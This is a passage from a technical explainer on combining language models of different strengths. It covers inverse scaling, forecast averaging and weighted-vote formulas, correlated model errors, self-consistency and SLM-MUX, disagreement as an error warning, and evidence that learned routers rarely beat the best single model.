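The same reversal occurred with real forecasts. Merrill and colleagues used simulated games of Freeciv, in which players build empires, and asked models to forecast quantities that often fall, such as a player's treasury or territory. For the longest forecasts, the correlation between a model's capability and the quality of its forecasts was −0.50 by CRPS, so more capable models tended to do worse. When the researchers turned the same forecasts into answers to yes-or-no questions, the correlation was +0.50. Which model does better on an input can therefore depend on whether the user needs a direction or an amount.

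Some of the historical tests, on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, used periods when the researchers knew the trend had broken, and that choice favours cautious forecasts. The measles data are more representative because they include every usable season in US states from 1928 to 1962, a total of 1,339 series. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64) and worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

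The more capable models often gave wider ranges, because the high end of the forecasts rose with capability while the low end changed little. The weaker models were therefore not simply more cautious. In one response about Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stop the rise but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Errors this large can dominate an average, so the correlations can't be used to tell how many individual series the weaker models forecast better.

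Zhou and colleagues drew a broader conclusion in the title of their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. In question answering, if a large model gives a wrong answer and a small one declines to answer, ordinary accuracy counts both as failures. If a right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero, the small model scores higher. Under that rule, a small model with 60 right answers, 5 wrong and 35 declined would score 55, while a large one with 70 right and 30 wrong would score 40.

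### Differences that come with size

Models of different sizes often also differ in their training data, later training or design, and any of these, rather than size, could explain the larger model's failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures how strongly models repeat an action that has just failed. Within a family, the larger model had a weaker tendency to do this, but two models of similar size from different sources could differ by several nats (a logarithmic unit; each nat is a factor of about 2.7). The estimated size at which the problem would disappear ranged from 20 to 79 billion parameters, depending on which model the researchers left out.

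Merrill and colleagues separated the effect of size from that of later training by comparing four versions of Llama 3.1. They tested a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version further trained to follow instructions, each at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All four forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics. Greater size and instruction training each made the long-range forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse still. Instruction training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the 70B model and on 63% for the 405B model. If the researchers had compared only a small base model with a large instruction-trained one, they would have attributed both effects to size.

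Instruction training also strengthened the inverse trend on one Inverse Scaling Prize task, in which the model must repeat a sentence without correcting the mistakes in it. This is surprising, since the training is supposed to make models better at following instructions.

The effect of a model's design is harder to separate from the effect of its size. The largest Qwen3 model that Su and colleagues tested is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token, and there was no dense model of the same total size to compare it with. They acknowledge this problem when discussing why step-by-step reasoning helped only the mixture-of-experts models.

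If a failure appears in several model families, one developer's training method is less likely to be the cause. Most of the Prize tasks had inverse trends in a majority of the families tested. Saxena and colleagues found 22 cases of a smaller model beating a larger one on multi-view reasoning, across all four model families in their study. But developers use much of the same public data and similar methods, so even a widespread failure may come from how they train large models rather than from size itself.

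### Which failures can a prompt remove?

Wei and colleagues found that adding a single solved example to the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on all four tasks where PaLM's accuracy still fell with size. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with size on four tasks, including NeQA, and all sizes were nearly perfect on Modus Tollens. On Redefine, a task where the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, the trend improved mainly because the smaller models did worse.

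Solved examples also helped in one of Gema and colleagues' tasks, predicting students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer. After it saw examples of other students and their grades, it relied mainly on study hours however long it reasoned.

Telling a model what it is forecasting had less consistent effects. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation between capability and forecast quality changed from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the hyperinflation episodes made no difference, even though models correctly identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. A general warning that the trend might not continue did not help in either case.

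Asking a model to reason more can make its answers worse. In Su and colleagues' test, doing so lowered the pass rates of dense Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters but raised those of the mixture-of-experts models.

More training can help when prompts are unreliable. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples to teach the 8B Qwen model to ignore stray instructions. With the real instruction in a system prompt, the training raised its pass rate from 60% to 75.5%, and its scores on two general tests of instruction following did not fall. For image classifiers that rely on a misleading background, Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding most of the common examples worked much better than giving the rare ones more weight. A large classifier trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it, on average and on the group with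 the lowest accuracy.

If a new prompt makes the large model succeed, the model already had the ability, and using that prompt may be cheaper than running a second model. But the new prompt has to be tested on a fresh sample of all the inputs, because a prompt that fixes the large model's failures may also cause errors on inputs the model used to get right.

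## When does adding a weaker model's answer help?

If no prompt fixes the large model's failures, adding a second model's answer might. Suppose both models have already answered and a system has to combine their answers. A model that is worse on average can improve the combined answer, but only if it isn't too much worse and doesn't make too many of the same mistakes. Simple formulas give these limits for numerical estimates and for votes.

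### Averaging two estimates

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, analysed how to combine two forecasts of the same quantity. Suppose that neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low. Let *s*₁ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the better forecaster's errors and *s*₂ that of the weaker one's. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors, which is high if the forecasters tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. If the weaker forecast has weight *w* and the better one has weight 1 − *w*, the average squared error of the combination, called its variance, is:

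variance = (1 − *w*)²*s*₁² + *w*²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*s*₁*s*₂

For a very small *w*, this is approximately *s*₁² − 2*ws*₁(*s*₁ − ρ*s*₂). A little weight on the weaker forecast therefore reduces the variance only if:

ρ < *s*₁/*s*₂

Setting the derivative of the variance to zero gives the best weight:

*w* = (*s*₁² − ρ*s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂)

Suppose the weaker forecaster's errors are typically 1.5 times as large, so *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₂ = 1.5. The correlation limit is then 1/1.5, or 0.67.

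| Error correlation | Best weight for the weaker forecast | Variance with that weight | Variance of an equal average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.8 | none | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The better forecaster alone has a variance of 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker forecast gets a weight of 0.14 and lowers the variance by less than 4%. A plain average of the two helps only if the correlation is below 0.25.

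At a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the weaker forecaster a negative weight, −0.24. Both forecasters usually miss in the same direction, and the weaker one misses by more, so moving away from its forecast cancels some of the shared error. This would lower the variance by about 5%, but it depends on knowing the correlation precisely.

Even positive weights are hard to choose well. With a correlation of 0.5, using a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.14 cancels the whole gain. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that simple averages have often done better in practice than the theoretically best weights. The usual explanation is that errors in estimating those weights reduce accuracy more than the weights improve it.

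Language models' forecasting errors can be very similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, with an average of 0.77. At that average correlation, a weaker model is worth including only if its errors are typically less than 1.3 times as large as the better model's. Averaging even three equally good models would reduce the error variance by only 15%.

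Human forecasters typically have error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to the same study. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three equally good forecasters would reduce the variance by 53%. Some of the correlation between the models' errors may come from the events themselves, since most sensible forecasters will miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

### Weighting votes

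A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. Suppose that three models with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% answer questions with two options, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if both weaker models are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%), or if the best model and exactly one weaker model are right (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 37.8%). The total is 86.8%, 3.2 points below the best model's accuracy.

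Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied the best way to weight such votes. As *Ranking of weighted majority rules* states their result, the best rule is always a weighted majority. The weights follow from comparing two probabilities. Suppose that the models in group A choose one option and those in group B choose the other, and let *p*ᵢ be the accuracy of model *i*. If A is right, the probability of this split is the product of *p*ᵢ over A times the product of 1 − *p*ᵢ over B. If B is right, the two groups swap roles. Dividing one probability by the other gives the comparison in Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. Group A is more likely to be right if:

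product of *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over A > product of *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over B

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each model's vote should have the weight:

*w*ᵢ = log[*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

The odds that a model is right are *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 9 for a 90% model and 2.33 for a 70% model. Two 70% models that agree have combined odds of 2.33² = 5.4, so their answer should not replace the 90% model's. If three agree, the odds are 12.7 and their answer should replace it.

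With one 90% model and three 70% models, the weighted vote is right if the best model is right and at least one of the other three is too (0.9 × 0.973 = 87.6%), or if the best model is wrong and the other three are all right (0.1 × 0.343 = 3.4%). The total is 91%, one point more than the best model alone. A plain majority vote that broke ties at random would be right only 84.7% of the time.

In a weighted vote between two models, the better one always has the larger weight, so the weaker one's vote never changes the result. A single weaker forecast can help when forecasts are averaged, though. To gain from a second vote, a system needs more information, such as how confident each model is on the question.

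### When the votes are not independent

According to Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, these weights require that the errors be independent and that the two options be equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Even moderate correlation between errors can turn the gain into a loss.

Suppose that the three 70% models now have errors that are independent of the best model's but correlated with each other. They are all right on 45% of questions and all wrong on 10%, instead of the 34.3% and 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between any two of them is 0.29, lower than the averages of 0.38 and 0.46 that Chen measured. If the system still uses their answer whenever all three agree, it corrects the best model on 4.5% of questions (0.1 × 0.45) and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one on 9% (0.9 × 0.10). Accuracy falls from the best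 model's 90% to 85.5%.

Pairwise error correlations do not fully determine how well a vote works. The first section described two sets of three models in which every model is wrong half the time and every pair has independent errors. The number of models that fail on an input is always odd in one set and always even in the other.

| | Odd number fail | Even number fail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of each model | 50% | 50% |
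| Correlation between any two | 0 | 0 |
| All-wrong rate | 25% | 0% |
| Oracle's accuracy | 75% | 100% |
| Majority vote on two-option questions | 75% | 25% |

In the first set, only one model fails on three inputs out of four, and the other two outvote it. In the second, two models fail on three inputs out of four and outvote the one that is right. The second set therefore has a much worse vote, despite its higher ceiling. If the errors of all three models were independent, the oracle would score 87.5% and the vote 50%. A developer therefore has to run a vote on a graded sample to know how well it works.

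### Votes with more than two options

Agreement between weaker models is stronger evidence when a question has more options, provided their wrong answers vary. If there are *k* options and each model's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same derivation gives a weight of log[(*k* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)]. With four options, two 70% models that agree have combined odds of 7 × 7 = 49, against 27 for the 90% model, so their answer should now take precedence.

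Suppose the 90%, 70% and 70% models vote on four-option questions, and the best model's answer wins if all three disagree. The two weaker models choose the same wrong option on 3% of questions (0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓), so the vote is right on 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 92.2% of questions. With two options, the vote of the same three models was right on 86.8%.

This gain depends on wrong answers being spread across the options, and they usually aren't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On HELM (71 models and 14,042 four-option questions), they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard (349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options), they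 did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

If the two 70% models choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both fail, they do so on 5.4% of all questions instead of 3%. The vote then scores 90.0% and loses almost all of its gain over the best model, even though each model's failure rate is unchanged and the failures are still independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The study concludes that no rule for combining the answers without an answer key could recover this difference. But a result for simple majority voting, which counts the worst model's answer as much as the best model's,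 can't establish that for other rules.

### Which models make the same mistakes?

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to find which features of two models predict agreement on wrong answers. On HELM, having the same developer raised predicted agreement by only 2 percentage points, while having both models one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they have no publicly stated connection.

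Chen likewise found that models' errors were about as correlated across families as within them. On the harder test, the average error correlation was 0.40 for models from the same family and 0.38 for models from different ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for that:

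similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, if their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 65.3%. If they choose the same option on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would.

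Wrong answer keys can make models look more alike than they are, which may exaggerate the trend. Suppose that 3% of the keys are wrong and that two models both give the true answer on those questions. If the grader marks both models wrong on 30% of all the questions, the wrong keys account for a tenth of their shared failures. If it marks two better models both wrong on only 6%, the wrong keys account for half. Two models that knew every true answer would have a similarity of 1, even though neither had made a mistake. The trend may still be real, but it is safest to measure it on questions whose keys someone has checked.

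Similarity also skews the results when a third model judges the answers. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-text answers without seeing the key, and each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

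A weaker model's answers can also be useful as training data. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and trained the stronger model in each pair on the weaker one's answers. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike.

### What more answers from the best model would do

A combination of answers from different models should be compared with the same number of answers from the best model alone, or with as many as the same computing budget allows. The usual way to combine one model's answers is self-consistency, which samples several and returns the most common.

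On a two-option question, the majority of three independent answers from a model with success probability *p* is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This raises a success probability of 0.8 to 0.90 but lowers one of 0.4 to 0.35. A second model is therefore most valuable on questions that the best model usually gets wrong, because taking more answers from the best model corrects only its occasional mistakes and reinforces its usual ones.

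This comparison matters for the mixture-of-agents method, in which one model writes a final answer after reading answers from several others. In 2025 Li and colleagues tested a version called Self-MoA, which takes all the initial answers from the best model. According to Chen, they found that Self-MoA often did better than mixing different models, and concluded that mixing helps only if the models are similarly good.

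Chen's own results are consistent with this. The 15 models in the main experiment form 455 possible groups of three. An unweighted majority vote scored on average 10 points below the best member of the group on the harder test, MMLU-Pro, and 2 points below on the mix of easier tests.

Chen then compared three answers from the best model with one answer from each of three different models, this time using only six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across the best model's repeated answers and 0.42 across different models. On MMLU-Pro, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 different divisions of the sampled answers, and the mixed group scored higher every time, by 1 to 5 points.

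Including a weaker model's answer worked better here than using the same number of answers from the best model alone, though the two options may have differed in cost. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and the result predates an audit that found grading errors in that test.

### Choosing the most consistent model

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SLM-MUX*, proposed a method that keeps weaker models from outvoting the best one. Each small model answers the question several times, and the system returns the most common answer from the most consistent model. If two models are equally consistent, it uses the one that did better on an earlier set of questions.

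In the first trial, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B answered each question three times. The single-model baselines use whichever of the three did best on each test:

| | MATH | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single model, one answer | 56.8% | 38.9% | 84.2% |
| Best single model, self-consistency | 58.0% | 42.4% | 86.8% |
| Debate among the three models | 51.6% | 36.8% | 80.8% |
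| SLM-MUX | 61.8% | 42.1% | 87.8% |

SLM-MUX scored 3 to 5 points higher than one answer from the best model. Compared with self-consistency, it gained 3.8 points on MATH and 1 on GSM8K, and lost 0.3 on GPQA. SLM-MUX used nine answers per question, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many self-consistency used, so the two methods may not have used equal computation. Self-consistency, which samples one model repeatedly, achieved about a quarter of SLM-MUX's gain over a single answer on MATH, about 70% of it on GSM8K, and slightly more than all of it on GPQA.

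The debate result suggests that letting small models read each other's answers can make things worse. An AI classifier attributed 60% of the failed debates on MATH to groupthink, in which the models converged on a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues then searched for pairs of models that complemented each other. They scored pairs higher when at least one model was often right, and lower when one was consistently wrong while the other was right. Together, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.0% on MATH, against 75.5% for the better model alone. The best pairs for the other two tests gained about as much, but none of these comparisons gave the better model extra answers. Qwen has less than a third of Mistral's parameters, so three Qwen answers take less computation than one Mistral answer of similar length. A fair test would therefore compare three answers from each model with about four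 from Mistral alone.

In another test, the researchers used the same search to choose combinations of up to five models:

| Number of models | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (the best) | 48.0% | 90.2% | 78.2% |
| 2 | 50.2% | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 91.3% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 49.2% | 91.4% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 90.8% | 80.6% |

Here the best single model scored higher than in the previous test, and a second model added only 1.3 to 2.2 points. On GPQA, all five models together did worse than the best one alone. Each new model can be right where the others fail, but it can also be consistently wrong and displace a correct answer.

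The mathematical argument for the method has the same weakness. Suppose that *K* models each answer *N* times, and that on a given question the best model's success probability exceeds every other model's by at least γ. Wang and colleagues show that the system picks the best model with probability at least:

1 − 2(*K* − 1)e^(−*N*γ²/2)

The proof assumes that wrong answers rarely match each other, so only a model that is often right will be consistent. Kim and colleagues' results make this assumption doubtful for multiple-choice questions. The guarantee also requires many answers. For two models and a lead of 0.3, each model must answer 82 times before the guarantee reaches 95%. With nine answers each, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

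In some of the other trials, pairs of models of similar quality gained more than unequal pairs. On HumanEval, a programming test, two models that scored 87.0% and 89.3% alone reached 93.9% together. A pair that scored 17.8% and 48.5% reached 50.6%.

Wang and colleagues also combined GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MATH-500, GPT-4o scored 73.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92.1%, and the combination scored 92.8%. On GPQA, the scores were 50.7%, 51.1% and 60.1%. The 9-point gain on GPQA may come partly from GPT-4o supplying answers where Gemini 2.5 Flash's were cut off or unreadable, rather than from complementary strengths. In the same paper, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.6% on GPQA by itself, so such failures may have lowered the newer model's score.

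The researchers report that two small models can also beat a much larger one. The best pairs scored 49.9% on GPQA, compared with 44.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, and 93.7% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4%. The larger model scored slightly higher on MATH. The pairs' scores are the best results from trying between two and nine answers per model. The researchers don't report repeated answers for the 72B model, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would still lose with an equal budget.

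### Ten small models against GPT-4.1

In *The Avengers*, Zhang, Li and colleagues combined ten open models of about 7 billion parameters each. Their system groups similar questions into 64 clusters and finds the model that does best on each. For a new question, it samples ten answers from the best model for the nearest cluster and returns the most common one.

Averaged over 15 tests, the system scored 70.5, while the best single small model scored 60.9 with the same ten-answer vote. Choosing the best small model for each test would have scored 69.6, so almost all of the 9.6-point gain came from matching models to types of task, and only about one point came from any finer matching.

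The system also scored 1.3 points higher than GPT-4.1, which averaged 69.2. However, the small models had ten answers per question to vote on, and Zhang and colleagues report no such voting for GPT-4.1. In a separate test without the programming tasks, a single answer per question scored 59.2 and a ten-answer vote scored 67.0. That 7.8-point gain is much larger than the system's lead, so GPT-4.1 might well have been ahead if it had also had ten answers.

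That separate test also compared ways of using the answers after the system had chosen suitable models. A method that drew on several models scored 66.4, slightly less than the 67.0 for repeated answers from one model. Asking a model to merge the different answers into a new one scored 56.7, worse than using a single answer. Adding answers from weaker models did not improve the score once the system had found the best model for a type of question.

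### Disagreement as a warning

A weaker model's answer can be useful even when it should never replace the stronger model's, because disagreement suggests that one of them is wrong. The two models in the first section's example have accuracies of 90% and 83%, and both are wrong on 70 of the 1,000 inputs. If they agree on 60% of those 70, as the average pair on HELM did, they give the same wrong answer on 42 inputs.

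| | Inputs | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The two models agree | 842 | 800 | 42 |
| The two models disagree | 158 | 100 | 58 |

The large model is wrong on 5% of the inputs where the two models agree and on 37% of those where they disagree. Its answer is still the better choice when they disagree, since it is right on 100 of those 158 inputs and the small model is right on only 30. But a person who checked just those 158 answers would find 58 of the large model's 100 errors. Correcting them would raise its accuracy from 90% to 95.8%. This is higher than the oracle's 93% because the person can supply answers that neither model gave.

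Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a version that doesn't require a second answer. One model answers, and a second model, the verifier, reads the answer and calculates how probable each token of it is. The verifier's perplexity on the answer is:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of the answer's tokens)

If the answer is a single letter and the verifier gives it a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. If the probability is 0.05, the perplexity is 20, which suggests an error.

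The baseline was the first model's own uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible tokens. Each signal's score is how often it was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%. On MMLU, the verifier's perplexity scored 73% on average and the first model's own uncertainty scored 59%. On GSM8K, the figures were 62% and 58%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better.

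Comparing the two models' actual answers usually worked at least as well. The following results are for pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 5 points:

| Warning signal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier's perplexity on the answer | 75% | 62% |
| Verifier gives a different answer | 76% | 90% |
| Ten answers from the first model vary in meaning | 61% | 73% |

Reading an answer takes less computation than writing one, but the saving depends on the answer's length. On MMLU, the answer is a single letter, so reading it takes the verifier about as much computation as choosing its own. On GSM8K, reading a long solution takes much less computation than writing one, but the signal is much weaker than on MMLU. The method therefore works better on MMLU, even though it saves little computation there.

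On these two tests, spending the same amount on more answers from the first model would not have worked as well. Even ten answers from the first model gave a less reliable warning than one from the verifier. But the verifier was at least as accurate as the first model in every pair, so the results don't show how well a weaker verifier would do.

On MMLU, how much more accurate the verifier was than the answering model made almost no difference to how well it flagged wrong answers. Some of the best results came from pairing models of similar size from different families. When Qwen2.5-7B read OLMo-3 7B's answers, its perplexity was higher on the wrong answer in 90% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, while OLMo's own uncertainty did no better than guessing. These results give some reason to expect that a slightly weaker verifier could work on multiple-choice questions.

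Results were less encouraging on TriviaQA, where the warnings were better when the verifier was much more accurate than the first model. In one pair with accuracies only a point apart, the verifier's perplexity scored 42%, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 85%. When both models lack the same facts, the verifier may assign a high probability to a wrong answer, or a low one to a right answer merely because of its wording.

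## Can a router tell from the question which model to trust?

A router chooses a model from the question alone, so unlike a vote, it needs only one model's answer. Some routers cut costs without losing accuracy, but few are much more accurate than the best single model, even when the oracle gap is large.

### How a router is trained

Training a router starts with questions that every model has already answered. A grader labels each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) provides more than 405,000 such results so that researchers can develop and compare routers on the same data.

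A program called an encoder turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The router learns to use the embedding to predict how likely each model is to succeed.

If only accuracy matters, the router picks the model with the highest prediction. If cost matters too, it subtracts a penalty. *The Routing Plateau* uses this score:

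score = (1 − *w*) × predicted success probability − *w* × cost

Cost is expressed as a fraction of the most expensive model's cost on that question, and *w* sets how much cost matters. Suppose the router predicts 90% for the large model and 80% for the small one, which costs a tenth as much. With *w* = 0, it picks the large model. With *w* = 0.2, the large model scores 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 and the small one scores 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62, so it picks the small one. The router switches to the small model when *w* rises above 0.1.

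Some routers learn from other kinds of labels. RouteLLM, which chooses between one strong and one weak model, learns mainly from people's preferences. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), it can route between two new models without retraining. It works less well if the new strong model beats the new weak one on different questions than the old strong model beat the old weak one.

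### A nearest-neighbour router, step by step

One of the simplest routers needs no neural network of its own beyond the encoder:

1. Store the embedding of every training question, with a record of which models answered it correctly.
2. When a new question arrives, compute its embedding.
3. Find the *k* stored questions with the most similar embeddings.
4. For each model, calculate the share of those *k* questions that it got right. This is its predicted success probability.
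5. Subtract any cost penalty and send the question to the model with the highest score.

Suppose *k* is 10, and the small model got 8 of the 10 nearest questions right and the large one 7. The router picks the small model, but a difference of one question could easily be luck. A larger *k* reduces the role of luck but brings in questions less like the new one. If *k* equaled the number of training questions, the predictions would be the models' overall accuracies, and the router would always pick the best single model.

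*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that nearest-neighbour routers matched or beat more complex ones and ran 13 to 14 times faster. They work because similar questions tend to suit the same models. If even the nearest stored questions are unusually far from the new one, the prediction has little evidence behind it, and the system can fall back on a default model.

However, a question's neighbours may reveal little more than its type of task. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that in two collections of questions, 95.5% and 97.3% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours came from the same family of tasks as the question. Looking up the best model for each family was competitive with the nearest-neighbour router.

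### More accuracy or lower cost?

In the first section's example, a router's choice matters only on the 130 inputs that exactly one model gets right. The large model is right on 100 of them, or 77%, so a router has to choose correctly more often than that to raise accuracy. If it chose correctly on 75% of them, it would get about 97 right, fewer than the large model alone.

The break-even point is high because the small model has far fewer wins than the large one. If a router correctly sends the small model 15 of its 30 wins but also sends it 15 of the large model's 100 wins, the router gains nothing.

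Saving money at equal accuracy is easier, because the router doesn't have to find inputs that only the small model gets right. Both models are right on 800 of the inputs. If the router could recognise half of those and send them to a small model that costs a tenth as much, the total cost would fall by 36% and accuracy would stay at 90%. Even an imperfect router may be worth using. Suppose the 400 inputs it sends to the small model include 15 that only the large model gets right and 5 that only the small one does. Accuracy then falls by one point, to 89%, for the same saving. Sending a random 400 inputs to the small model would save as much but lower accuracy to 87.2%. This random mixture is a useful baseline because it doesn't require training a router.

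Judging how hard a question is can help save money, but it isn't enough to beat the large model. In the simplest version of the item response formula given earlier, a model's chance of success depends only on its skill and the question's difficulty. The more skilled model then has a better chance on every question, so no router can be more accurate than that model alone. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) points out that the more skilled model's advantage is largest on questions of medium difficulty. If the two models have skills of 2 and 0, the advantage is 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1, but only 4 points at a difficulty of −3, where both usually succeed, or 5, where both usually fail.

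The researchers found the same pattern in real data when they sent a fifth of the questions to Claude Opus 5 and the rest to a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b. Overall accuracy was 6.3 points lower when Opus got the hardest fifth than when it got the second-hardest fifth. To beat the large model, a router has to identify questions that suit the small model better than the large one.

Shihab and colleagues recently tested three cost-aware routers on a pool of eight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Compared with using the best model for each test, the routers cut response time, the study's measure of cost, by 22–32%. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 69.9% to between 70.4% and 71.0%. A cascade cut response time by 38% and scored 70.0%.

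### Twenty-one routers with almost the same accuracy

In *The Routing Plateau*, a study from June 2026, Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five collections of graded answers. They combined the methods with six encoders and tuned each combination on separate validation questions. The table gives average accuracy across encoders when cost doesn't count:

| Collection | Models | Nearest-neighbour router | Best method | Spread of the top five methods |
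|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.36% | 68.38% | 0.07 points |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.16% | 67.51% | 0.52 points |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.08% | 82.12% | 0.23 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.78% | 86.85% | 0.21 points |

The top five methods had average scores within 0.22 points of each other across the five collections. None of the differences the researchers could test among them was statistically significant. The results were just as close when cost was included.

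Even the best combinations of method and encoder scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. On Nine-by-30k, the earlier check with repeated answers suggests that luck explains little of this gap.

Routing helped much more on one collection than on another. The oracle beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points, depending on the collection. On the collection where it led by 37.2, the best router scored at most 29.4 points below the oracle, and therefore at least 7.8 above the best single model. That collection was almost certainly EmbedLLM, which has by far the most models to choose from. On the collection where the oracle led by 11.4, the best router beat the best single model by at most 0.8 points.

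The researchers then checked whether better training would close the gap. They increased the number of training questions for the nine-model pool from 23,027 to 302,371, replaced a 110-million-parameter encoder with one of 340 million, and finetuned the encoder together with the router. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points, from 68.14% to 69.38%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. More data alone added 0.47 points, finetuning alone 0.42 and the larger encoder alone 0.13. A nearest-neighbour router with the extra data and larger encoder, but no finetuning, also scored 69.38%.

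### Learning which model is better overall

Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are better overall, not which model will succeed on a particular question. Their main evidence comes from questions that only a few models got right, at most three of the nine in the Nine-by-30k pool. On these questions, the routers picked each model about as often as they did on all questions and strongly favoured the model with the best overall accuracy, even though the correct answers were spread much more evenly across the pool.

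Questions that only one to three of the nine models answered correctly made up 14% of Nine-by-30k but accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. On average, the routers picked a model that answered incorrectly on 66% of these questions, compared with 7% of the easier ones. The nearest-neighbour router picked a correct model on 34% of them. Picking a model at random would succeed on 11% to 33%, depending on how many models had the correct answer.

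Two routers with almost the same accuracy can still choose different models for many questions. Some pairs disagreed on up to 70% of the questions in a collection, but each router was right about as often as the other on those questions, so their overall accuracy barely differed.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, reached a similar conclusion. They tested routers on 20 models of about 7 billion parameters and 15 sets of questions. Shihab and colleagues list the average accuracies, which include these:

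| Way of choosing a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Random choice for each question | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM's router | 71.2% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
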